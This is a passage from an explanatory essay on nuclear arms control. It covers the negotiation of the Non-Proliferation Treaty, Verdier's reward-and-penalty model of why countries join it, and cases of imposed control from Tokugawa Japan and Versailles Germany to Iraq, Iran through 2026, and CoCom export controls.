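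Inspection took longest to settle. Six Western European countries already had a joint inspectorate under Euratom, their atomic energy community, and did not want a second one. Moscow suspected that American allies would be inspecting themselves. The compromise let countries make arrangements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom could keep its inspectors while the IAEA checked that nobody was diverting nuclear material. In December 1967, a Soviet diplomat complained to American officials that the non-nuclear countries were ganging up on both superpowers, and that only a month or two remained to reach agreement. Moscow accepted the American text on inspection in January 1968.

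Other demands failed. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the superpowers to freeze their nuclear forces and give stronger guarantees against nuclear threats. Washington offered to promise not to use nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none, unless they joined an attack backed by a nuclear power. Moscow refused to make the same promise because it would have covered West Germany, where American nuclear weapons were based. Soviet leaders also had to answer criticism from inside their own bloc, including Romania's, which the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit … one might strip the thread* recounts.

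This was a real negotiation in the sense that weaker parties could change some of the terms. West Germany objected so successfully that Johnson joked the Germans had practically written the treaty. But nobody managed to change the division between the five countries that could keep nuclear weapons and everyone else, which Italian officials resented as "second-class status". The disarmament article also contains no deadline, numbers or penalty. The non-nuclear states therefore accepted a duty that inspectors could check in exchange for a promise to disarm that depended on the nuclear powers' good faith.

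In June 1968, 95 countries voted in the General Assembly to commend the treaty. On 1 July the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 others signed it, but many of the countries that worried Washington most did not.

### What it takes to make a country join

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) treats the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to all other countries. In his model, these other countries come in pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. The intensity of the rivalry, z, is how much a country gains if it has nuclear weapons and its rival does not, and how much it loses if the positions are reversed. The cost of building the weapons is c.

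Suppose z is 5 and c is 2. The table gives the results for one of the two countries when there is no treaty.

| | Rival stays unarmed | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Country stays unarmed** | 0 | −5 |
| **Country arms** | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, so both countries arm and end up with −2, although both would prefer 0. The nuclear powers can change the payoffs by giving a reward, a, to a country that joins the treaty and stays unarmed. They can also impose a penalty, d, on a country that refuses to join, for example by cutting off its nuclear fuel supply.

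If the rival joins, the country gets a by joining too, and z − c − d by refusing and arming. If the rival refuses, the country gets −z + a by joining and −c − d by refusing. Joining is at least as good in the first case if

a ≥ z − c − d

and in the second if

−z + a ≥ −c − d

Both conditions rearrange to the same one:

a + d ≥ z − c

In the example, the reward and the penalty must therefore add up to at least 5 − 2 = 3. A reward of 2 and a penalty of 1 are just enough. If the rival joins, the country gets 2 by joining and 3 − 1 = 2 by refusing. If the rival refuses, it gets −5 + 2 = −3 by joining and −2 − 1 = −3 by refusing.

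A reward of 3 alone would work equally well, and so would a penalty of 3 alone. Rewards and threats are interchangeable for the nuclear powers, but not for the two rivals, who each end up with 3 if the nuclear powers rely on rewards and 0 if they rely on threats. Even 0 is better than the −2 each would have had from an arms race, so two countries that join only because of threats can both gain from the treaty, provided the threats work on both.

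A country might also join and then cheat. Let q be the chance that nobody catches it, and s the punishment if somebody does. A cheat keeps the reward if it escapes detection, and loses the reward and suffers the punishment if it does not. Staying honest is at least as good if

(1 − q) × (a + s) ≥ z − c

With a reward of 2, the punishment must be at least 3 if a cheat has a 40 percent chance of escaping detection, and at least 8 if that chance is 70 percent. If the nuclear powers replace the reward with a bigger penalty for refusing to join, they must also punish cheats more harshly, because a member that receives no reward has less to lose when inspectors catch it.

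### The treaty alone, side deals or punishment

Verdier mainly asks why the superpowers combined a treaty open to all with separate deals for particular countries. A treaty offers every member the same terms, so a reward large enough for the most reluctant country is far more than most others need. Separate deals avoid this waste but require a negotiation for each one.

Suppose nine countries would each join for a reward of 1, and a tenth needs 6. If the treaty has to satisfy the tenth, the nuclear powers must give all ten countries 6, for a total of 60. If they instead offer everyone 1 through the treaty and give the tenth another 5 in a side deal, the total is only 15, though they have to conduct one extra negotiation. If an eleventh country needs 40 but its restraint is worth only 20 to the nuclear powers, they will let it stay out and penalise it for doing so.

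The real members and non-members fall into similar groups. Countries at peace with their neighbours, such as Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, joined quickly on the treaty's terms alone. The treaty gave them access to American fuel for research reactors, and in return they gave up weapons they had no plans to build.

Most countries in the middle group had a superpower's protection or got some other inducement. NATO's European members could rely on American nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies on Soviet ones. According to Verdier, Egypt held back partly because of American diplomacy, including assurances about Israel's intentions. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined as non-nuclear states with American mediation and money.

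India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. In December 1967, Canada's envoy warned Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, that if India refused to sign, the Canadian parliament would probably review Canada's aid to India and the two countries' nuclear cooperation. She replied that she had to keep the option of building a bomb because India faced a threat from China, with Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines". Pakistan would not sign without India. In the model's terms, z was too high for any reward or penalty on offer to change these countries' decisions.

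In any case, the nuclear powers could hardly have met India's demand that they reduce their own arsenals. Verdier points out that serious disarmament would have made their promises to protect other countries less believable. By disarming to bring India in, they might have lost several countries that had joined because they felt protected.

### Testing the model

Verdier tested these ideas using data on when 157 countries ratified the treaty. All but six had ratified by the end of the period he studied. He estimated how various conditions changed the rate at which countries that had not yet ratified did so.

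A long-running rivalry with a neighbour lowered a country's rate of ratification by 41 percent. A formal guarantee of protection from a superpower raised it by 71 percent. A fairly large increase in American aid raised it by only about 4 percent. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to ratify. Countries did not join faster as the number of members grew, which counts against the idea that they joined mostly because others had.

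These results are weaker than they look, because the effects of rivalry and protection appeared only after Verdier controlled for membership of the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries. Its members were slower to ratify even though they had an American guarantee, which Verdier could not readily explain. Latin American countries had already made their own treaty against nuclear weapons in 1967, so perhaps some of their governments saw less need for a second one.

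It is also unclear why countries with security guarantees joined the treaty. NATO was almost twenty years old when the treaty opened for signature, so its members had not received protection in exchange for signing. A protected country may have joined because it felt safe without a bomb, which would be close to free consent. It may instead have joined because it feared losing the protection, which would not be, or because it generally did what its protector wanted.

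Coe and Vaynman tested their theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or broke its rules. They argue that voluntary membership and coercion depended on each other. Most countries preferred a world with few nuclear powers and would stay unarmed if others did. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and if they had got it, their neighbours might have decided to arm too. The superpowers could coerce these countries only because there were so few of them. They also had to act together, because otherwise one could have restrained its allies while the other armed its own.

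The data supported these predictions, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, an effect that earlier studies had not found. Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on the central articles, but he objects that the theory makes their behaviour look more consistent than it was. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it, because a nuclear India might help balance China. The United States was similarly lenient with Pakistan after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

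### The suppliers' cartel

India's test also exposed a gap in the treaty. Members had to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but a country that stayed out could still buy nuclear equipment if it accepted inspections at the plant that used it. Some countries therefore got a better deal by staying out.

In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel for nuclear fuel and technology, and drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export they would control. In Verdier's model, such a cartel raises d, the penalty for staying out, without any threat of attack.

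The cartel soon split over money. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium and wanted strict limits. France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can also produce material for bombs. The group did not meet or update its list for thirteen years, although the technology was changing quickly.

Between 1977 and 1991, countries joined the treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. Among those that had not joined, Brazil and Argentina began weapons programmes and South Africa built a bomb. Four members, Libya, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, started to break the rules. In 1992, after inspectors found how much Iraq had hidden, France and Germany rejoined the effort. The group extended its controls to thousands of items, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger model for inspections. Argentina, Brazil,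 Chile, Algeria and several countries in southern Africa joined the treaty in the 1990s.

Verdier gives the cartel much of the credit, since few of these countries received a special reward. But the Cold War and apartheid in South Africa ended in the same years, and civilian governments had already replaced military ones in Argentina and Brazil during the 1980s. His statistics cannot separate the effect of the cartel's revival from that of the end of the Cold War, because they happened at almost the same time. The slump of 1977 to 1991 is better evidence that a cartel becomes less effective once some of its members prefer to sell.

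### Pressure on allies

The superpowers had the most influence over countries that depended on them. West Germany was the most important case. Its chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, disliked the treaty's restrictions, and his finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, strongly opposed signing. According to an American source inside the government, Kiesinger told his advisers in January 1968 that the country should act as a "good ally" and not stand in the way. He still did not sign, but his successor, Willy Brandt, who had supported the treaty as foreign minister, signed it in 1969.

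American officials spent much of the intervening time reassuring the Germans that the treaty would not disturb NATO's nuclear arrangements. West Germany had also obtained a shorter term for the treaty, inspectors from its own region and a place in nuclear planning. But it relied on American troops for its defence, so its government would have found an American request harder to refuse than one from Mexico.

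The United States pressured South Korea more openly. In the 1970s South Korea announced that it would buy a French plant to separate plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor that South Korea was building, but also promised to keep American forces in the country. South Korea gave up the purchase. Something similar happened in Taiwan in 1975 and 1976. Both governments had supported the treaty in the 1968 vote and signed it, but this had not settled whether they would try to get the means to build a bomb.

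Two American political scientists disagree about how much of this was coercion. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons emphasises persuasion. She argues that countries with close ties to the American-led order usually joined the regime's agreements after diplomatic requests, because they valued that order and benefited from it. The United States needed costly inducements or threats mostly for countries outside that order.

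Nicholas Miller, in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), puts more weight on sanctions. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws to cut off aid to countries that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology. From then on, a country that depended on the United States could work out what it would lose by starting a weapons programme. Miller argues that this deterred most such countries from starting one. The United States therefore imposed sanctions mainly on countries that had less to lose, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

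These accounts are hard to tell apart because in both, a dependent country complies and the United States rarely has to carry out a threat. They may partly describe different decisions. Persuasion seems to explain well why many countries signed, since most were giving up little, but it explains less well why South Korea and Taiwan gave up equipment they had already tried to get. American pressure also had limits, even with friendly countries. Maddux and Macdonald review a study by Miller and Or Rabinowitz of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. The United States failed to stop any of the three from building weapons, then persuaded them not to test or openly reveal them.

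### Countries that chose restraint

Sweden is a better example of consent. It was outside NATO, had a nuclear weapons programme and could probably have completed a bomb. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily" but had no desire to. He hoped that an agreement between the great powers would spare his government the decision. Sweden later joined the treaty without the kind of guarantee or side deal that NATO members had.

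But Erlander added that Sweden's choice would depend on whether West Germany got the bomb. Swedish restraint was voluntary partly because other countries were restraining West Germany. Scholars also disagree about why Sweden joined. Bell and colleagues (2023) include it with West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded, whereas Verdier says it joined because the treaty itself offered enough.

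Domestic politics could matter as much as outside pressure. Australia's prime minister in 1968, John Gorton, did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years in a region whose future he could not predict. Officials in the Australian atomic energy agency were confident they could build a weapon at short notice. Australia signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1973, after the Labor Party came to power. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues more generally that leaders' need to survive in domestic politics may have shaped nuclear decisions more than international rules did.

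### Making the treaty permanent

The 25-year term that Italy and West Germany had won gave the non-nuclear states a second chance to bargain. In 1995 the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty forever or for limited periods. Most of them were undecided in the early 1990s, according to Selezneva (2025). Organisers expected about 170 countries to attend the conference, so any option needed at least 86 votes. The United States and its allies had about 25 and the group once associated with the Soviet Union had about 20, so the two Cold War blocs together were about 40 votes short.

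The conference made the treaty permanent without a vote, as the nuclear powers wanted. In return, they accepted a stronger review process, a goal of completing a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The non-nuclear states had again changed the terms, but they had given up their best leverage, because the treaty would no longer expire if the nuclear powers disappointed them.

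Members still disagreed over the Middle East resolution twenty years later. At the 2015 review conference, the United States blocked agreement over a proposal for talks on the zone. Russia blocked agreement at the next conference, in 2022, over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its forces had occupied.

The 2026 conference in New York failed too. After four weeks of talks, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided there was no consensus and did not put the final draft forward. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a major reason was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the paragraph, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection.

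The five nuclear powers quarrelled throughout the conference but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first draft and the last, including language on not using nuclear weapons first and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The other members won one argument, keeping a passage in support of the test ban despite a United States attempt to delete it.

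The nuclear powers' shared interest in their own privileges may not be enough to keep them enforcing the treaty together. The Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, warned in a January 2026 brief that an arms race among the United States, Russia and China would push more countries to seek nuclear weapons, though it thinks all three still have good reason to cooperate. Bell and colleagues expect that as its influence declines, the United States will have to "pay more" for agreements with countries that might build nuclear weapons. In Verdier's formula, if the penalty for staying out gets weaker, the reward for joining has to grow by the same amount.

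The failed conferences did not change anyone's legal obligations, and the treaty still has 191 members. A member can leave by giving three months' notice and citing a threat to its supreme interests. In 1968 a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally do most of the work towards a bomb as a member, then withdraw and finish it quickly. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, though Iran was still a member.

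## Control imposed by war, threats and denial of supplies

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up little by joining and won some changes to its terms. Other attempts to control weapons left the weaker side much less choice, because a stronger party had already defeated it, could attack it, or could stop it from buying what it needed. How well imposition works depends on what the stronger party demands, how it enforces the demand, how long the result lasts, and how much harm and expense it involves.

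### Guns in Japan after unification

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making large numbers of them for the warlords fighting over the country. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had almost finished uniting Japan, ordered farmers to hand over their swords, spears, bows and guns. He promised that the metal would go into a great statue of the Buddha, which would benefit the farmers in the next life. He also justified the order by saying that armed farmers were hard to tax and likely to rebel.

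The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, put the main gunmaking towns under official supervision and restricted whom the smiths could supply. They also controlled the regional lords who might have wanted enough guns for an army. They made many lords pull down all but one of their castles, and later kept the lords' families in the capital, effectively as hostages.

Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made this history famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He presented Japan as an advanced country that had almost abandoned firearms and gone back to the sword, partly because samurai disliked a weapon with which an untrained farmer could kill a skilled warrior. The story was encouraging for readers worried about nuclear weapons.

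Historians of Japan object that the country never gave up guns. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers used with official permission to keep boar and deer off their crops. The lords also kept arsenals and schools of gunnery. Demand for new guns fell largely because Japan had no major war for more than two centuries after a rebellion in 1637 and 1638.

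The shoguns therefore controlled who could organise an army, which is a more ordinary thing for a government to do than removing a technology. This control lasted about 250 years. It depended on keeping foreign powers at a distance, because rulers who restrain a technology at home can fall far behind countries they don't rule. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and the lords hurried to buy modern weapons abroad, and in 1868 an alliance of domains with imported rifles helped to overthrow the shogunate.

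### German disarmament after the First World War

The victors of the First World War wrote the Treaty of Versailles and allowed Germany to respond only in writing. Germany won a few changes, then signed in June 1919 under threat of invasion. The treaty cut Germany's army to 100,000 long-serving volunteers and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. It also kept German forces out of the Rhineland, the region next to France and Belgium, which left western Germany open to an Allied advance.

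Allied officers spent seven years in Germany supervising the destruction of weapons. They got rid of most of the heavy equipment, although German officials and factory owners hid what they could. The German army also kept a general staff, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned, by calling it the Troop Office.

Germany did its more ambitious cheating abroad. The arms maker Krupp worked with a Swedish company on artillery, and a German-backed firm in the Netherlands designed submarines. The Soviet Union, which was not a party to the treaty, let the German army train pilots at Lipetsk from the mid-1920s and, a few years later, tank crews near Kazan. In return, Soviet officers got access to German equipment and expertise.

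All of this preserved the designs and skills that Germany later needed to rearm quickly, though it did not give Germany a serious air force or tank force in the 1920s. Even the limit on the army's size helped Germany rearm, because commanders trained their few long-serving soldiers to lead a much bigger force. The Allies could count and melt down guns, but they had no comparable way to remove what German officers and engineers knew.

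The limits on large weapons held fairly well for about fourteen years, then the enforcers gave up. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, an industrial region, in 1923 over unpaid reparations. The occupation worsened Germany's economic collapse, angered Britain and made France reluctant to act alone again. The inspectors left Germany in 1927, and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and revealed an air force. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 percent as large as Britain's. In 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland and met no resistance.

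In the 1920s France could have launched a preventive attack on Germany with little danger, but Germany was too weak to make this seem necessary. By 1936 the threat was obvious, but French commanders thought that expelling German troops from the Rhineland might require a general mobilisation. An imposed arms limit needs someone willing to enforce it every year, even when a violation looks too small to fight over.

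### Iraq: an air raid, inspections and an invasion

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Israel's government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq did not rebuild the reactor, so in that narrow sense the attack succeeded.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes the wider success of the raid in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses Iraqi sources that became available after 2003. The reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. In her account, Iraqi scientists were exploring options before the raid, but Iraq had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started one in secret. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium,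 a slower and more difficult route that was easier to hide. A decade later, despite waste and mistakes, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Hal Brands and David Palkki, in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), use captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons for a future war with Israel in the late 1970s. On this evidence, the raid cannot have created his ambition, though it may still have made a vague ambition urgent. What Saddam would have done with a working reactor remains unknown. He might have made little progress towards a weapon for years, or expelled the inspectors and used the reactor to pursue a bomb.

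Bombing also missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme in the Gulf War of 1991. American planners knew of only a few nuclear sites when the air campaign began, and inspectors later found more than twenty. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and all material usable in nuclear weapons. Sanctions on Iraq's trade would continue until it did.

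These were probably the most intrusive inspections any state had accepted without being occupied, and Iraq constantly resisted them. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi forces trapped a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not give back documents about the weapons programme. Iraq admitted the full scale of its biological weapons work only in 1995, around the time Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

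The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return until November 2002. They had found no active weapons programme by March 2003, when the United States invaded. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

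The imposed disarmament had therefore worked, but the United States could not tell, which is partly why it went to war. Coe and Vaynman's explanation that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself accounts for part of this uncertainty. The inspectors' four-year absence also left American analysts relying on old information and defectors.

Iraqis suffered greatly in both stages. Sanctions impoverished the country. A famous estimate that they had killed half a million children relied on a survey that later surveys contradicted. By the time American forces left in 2011, the war had killed almost 4,500 American troops, and the Iraq Body Count project had recorded more than 100,000 civilian deaths from violence.

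### Iran: from a negotiated limit to war

An exiled opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the IAEA found Iran had violated its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. The dispute is mostly about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Power stations typically need less than 5 percent, and bombs about 90 percent.

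In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and to accept extra inspections. The other countries lifted sanctions in return. The parties negotiated this arrangement under pressure. The other countries had used sanctions to make Iran worse off without a deal, but Iran also got them to change their terms, since earlier Security Council resolutions had required it to stop enriching altogether.

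While the deal held, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, according to Deccan Herald's *Iran's main nuclear facilities, long in Israel's sights*. After President Trump withdrew in 2018, that time fell to weeks. Trump objected that the deal was too weak and did not cover Iran's missiles or its part in regional conflicts, and he brought back American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first but began to abandon them in 2019.

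*The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) explains why American pressure on Iran did not produce the better deal the United States had expected. China bought more Iranian oil in 2022, under American sanctions, than in 2017 without them. Iran had also built missiles and drones to retaliate against an attacker. When it fired missiles at American bases in Iraq in 2020, after the United States had killed one of its generals, Trump chose not to escalate. Anderson and colleagues concluded that American threats against Iran were becoming less believable. They were wrong about whether the United States would attack, but right that Iran could do serious harm to an attacker.

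By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* reports that this was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. In twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran.

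Inspections then began to collapse. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety and that Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them in November, on the day the agency's board passed another resolution about Iran's programme. In February 2026 Iran wrote that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". According to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), Iran had still let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged sites at least once since the strikes, but into none of the bombed ones.

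American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026, while American warships and aircraft gathered in the region. KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reports that Trump wanted Iran to end all uranium enrichment and cut back its missiles and its support for armed groups. Iran insisted on enriching, refused to send its uranium abroad and wanted sanctions lifted. The mediator, Oman's foreign minister, spoke of significant progress. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

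### Where Iran's programme and inspections stand

The new war did little damage to Iran's nuclear programme. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (The Straits Times, May 2026) reported that American estimates of the time Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed since the previous summer. The first row of the table covers only the making of bomb material, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows.

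| Period | Time Iran would need | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|---|
| **Under the 2015 deal** | At least a year to make material for one bomb | Declared nuclear sites and centrifuge workshops |
| **Just before June 2025** | Three to six months to build a bomb | Declared nuclear sites |
| **After the June 2025 strikes** | Nine months to a year to build a bomb | Undamaged sites |
| **After 28 February 2026** | No change | The Bushehr power plant |

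By these estimates, the strikes of June 2025 gained about six months, but that may understate the damage. ECFR's *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* finds that the strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 uranium-enriching centrifuges running at Natanz and Fordow. They also destroyed Iran's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Israel killed between 11 and 20 nuclear scientists, and it is hard to estimate how long replacing their experience will take. Even Israel does not allege that Iran is enriching uranium now.

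But the most dangerous material seems to have survived. The IAEA believes that just over 200 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan, probably too deep for American bombs. Iran could enrich it to weapons grade with relatively few centrifuges, and may be able to salvage some of the nearly 4,000 that were idle in June 2025. Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to see for the first time on the day Israel attacked. They still do not know exactly where it is.

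American intelligence agencies are highly confident that they would detect an attempt to dig out the uranium at Isfahan, which partly makes up for the absence of inspectors. Monitoring the site would not help with any uranium that Iran moved elsewhere before or during the bombing. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance and asked for access as soon as possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

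The IAEA has visited only Bushehr since the war began. In September its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Speaking for the United States, Britain, France and Germany, Farrey (2026) argued in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Iran objects on security grounds. Its deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). A month earlier, the IAEA's director general had said that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding those sites.

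As with Iraq, refusing inspections does not prove that Iran has a secret programme, because an inspector's report on what survived could serve as a list of targets.

The war has not made Iran accept the terms it rejected in Geneva. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement, but they failed and fighting resumed. In July, American intelligence analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In November, Iran was still refusing to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The United States seems to have changed its position more than Iran has. Trump had wanted a complete halt to enrichment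 in February, but in October Vice President Vance asked only for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity, without explaining what he meant.

Iran's main leverage is the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. An Iranian naval commander said in early December that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The Pentagon says it has spent $48.3 billion on the war, and Vance blamed the war for his party's defeat in the November elections. Trump has said he would attack again, but also that he does not need a deal. Iran's foreign minister said on 5 December that talks could resume if the United States was serious.

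### Do attacks stop weapons programmes?

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined all the known attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War. They found that attacks can delay a programme in some circumstances, but that past successes are a poor guide to future ones. States learn from earlier attacks and scatter their plants or bury them, as Iran did at Fordow.

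Attacks on nuclear programs have had very different results. In 1943 and 1944, Norwegian saboteurs and American bombers cut off Germany's supply of heavy water, which its scientists wanted for a reactor, but Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, which helped delay the station for decades, but Iran went on to develop uranium enrichment elsewhere. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have replaced it. Syria had depended on one large plant and a foreign supplier, so it lost nearly everything in one attack, whereas a state with its own engineers and material in several places can start again.

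These comparisons cannot show what would have happened without an attack. Attackers may choose the programmes that worry them most, which would make attacks look less effective than they are, or the ones they can easily destroy, which would make attacks look more effective than they are.

In an earlier article, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if they had recently fought the other state, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Neither the chance of success nor the danger of retaliation predicted attacks well.

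That finding fits poorly with the condition that a state attacks only if it expects to gain more than it loses. It suggests that fear of a particular enemy matters more than careful calculation. But the study counted attacks that states seriously considered together with those they carried out, and expected losses may matter most in the final decision to attack. In 1994 the United States prepared to bomb North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. American officials expected this to start a war that would devastate South Korea, and they negotiated a freeze instead. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb twelve years later.

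### Denying the Soviet bloc advanced technology

A state can also try to slow a rival by refusing to sell it technology. This costs far less than a war but works only if other sellers refuse too. In 1949 the United States and several Western European countries set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members eventually included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later took a similar approach to nuclear exports.

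CoCom's members largely negotiated its export controls among themselves but imposed them on the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty and met in Paris with little publicity. Members kept lists of arms, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. They had to agree unanimously to add an item to a list or to allow an exception for a particular sale. Each government then enforced the lists through its own laws.

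Western Europe traded more with the East than the United States did, so it had more to lose from an embargo. Washington first used aid to put pressure on European governments. The Battle Act of 1951 required the United States to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, unless the president made an exception. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson argued in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that this threat made the Europeans comply. Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), puts less weight on it. Presidents kept granting exceptions, and European governments accepted a broad embargo mainly when the Korean War made them fear a Soviet attack. Once that fear eased, they secured sharp cuts to the embargo lists in 1954. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter controls on trade with China despite American objections.

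The United States could also use its technology to influence what European companies sold. These companies often needed American permission to resell American parts, and those that broke the rules could lose their suppliers. But the United States could overuse this power. In 1982 it tried to stop European companies, including some that used American designs under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy resisted, and Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. President Reagan lifted the ban within months.

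Pressure worked better when an ally had clearly broken a rule it had accepted. In the early 1980s the Norwegian company Kongsberg and a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could help make quieter submarine propellers. After the sale became public in 1987, the US Congress restricted imports from the companies responsible, and Japan tightened its export laws.

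The controls lasted 44 years, far longer than the limits on Germany or the inspections in Iraq. Nobody knows exactly how much they slowed the Soviet Union, which still got Western technology through spies and front companies. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that American export controls cost the country's economy about $9 billion a year.

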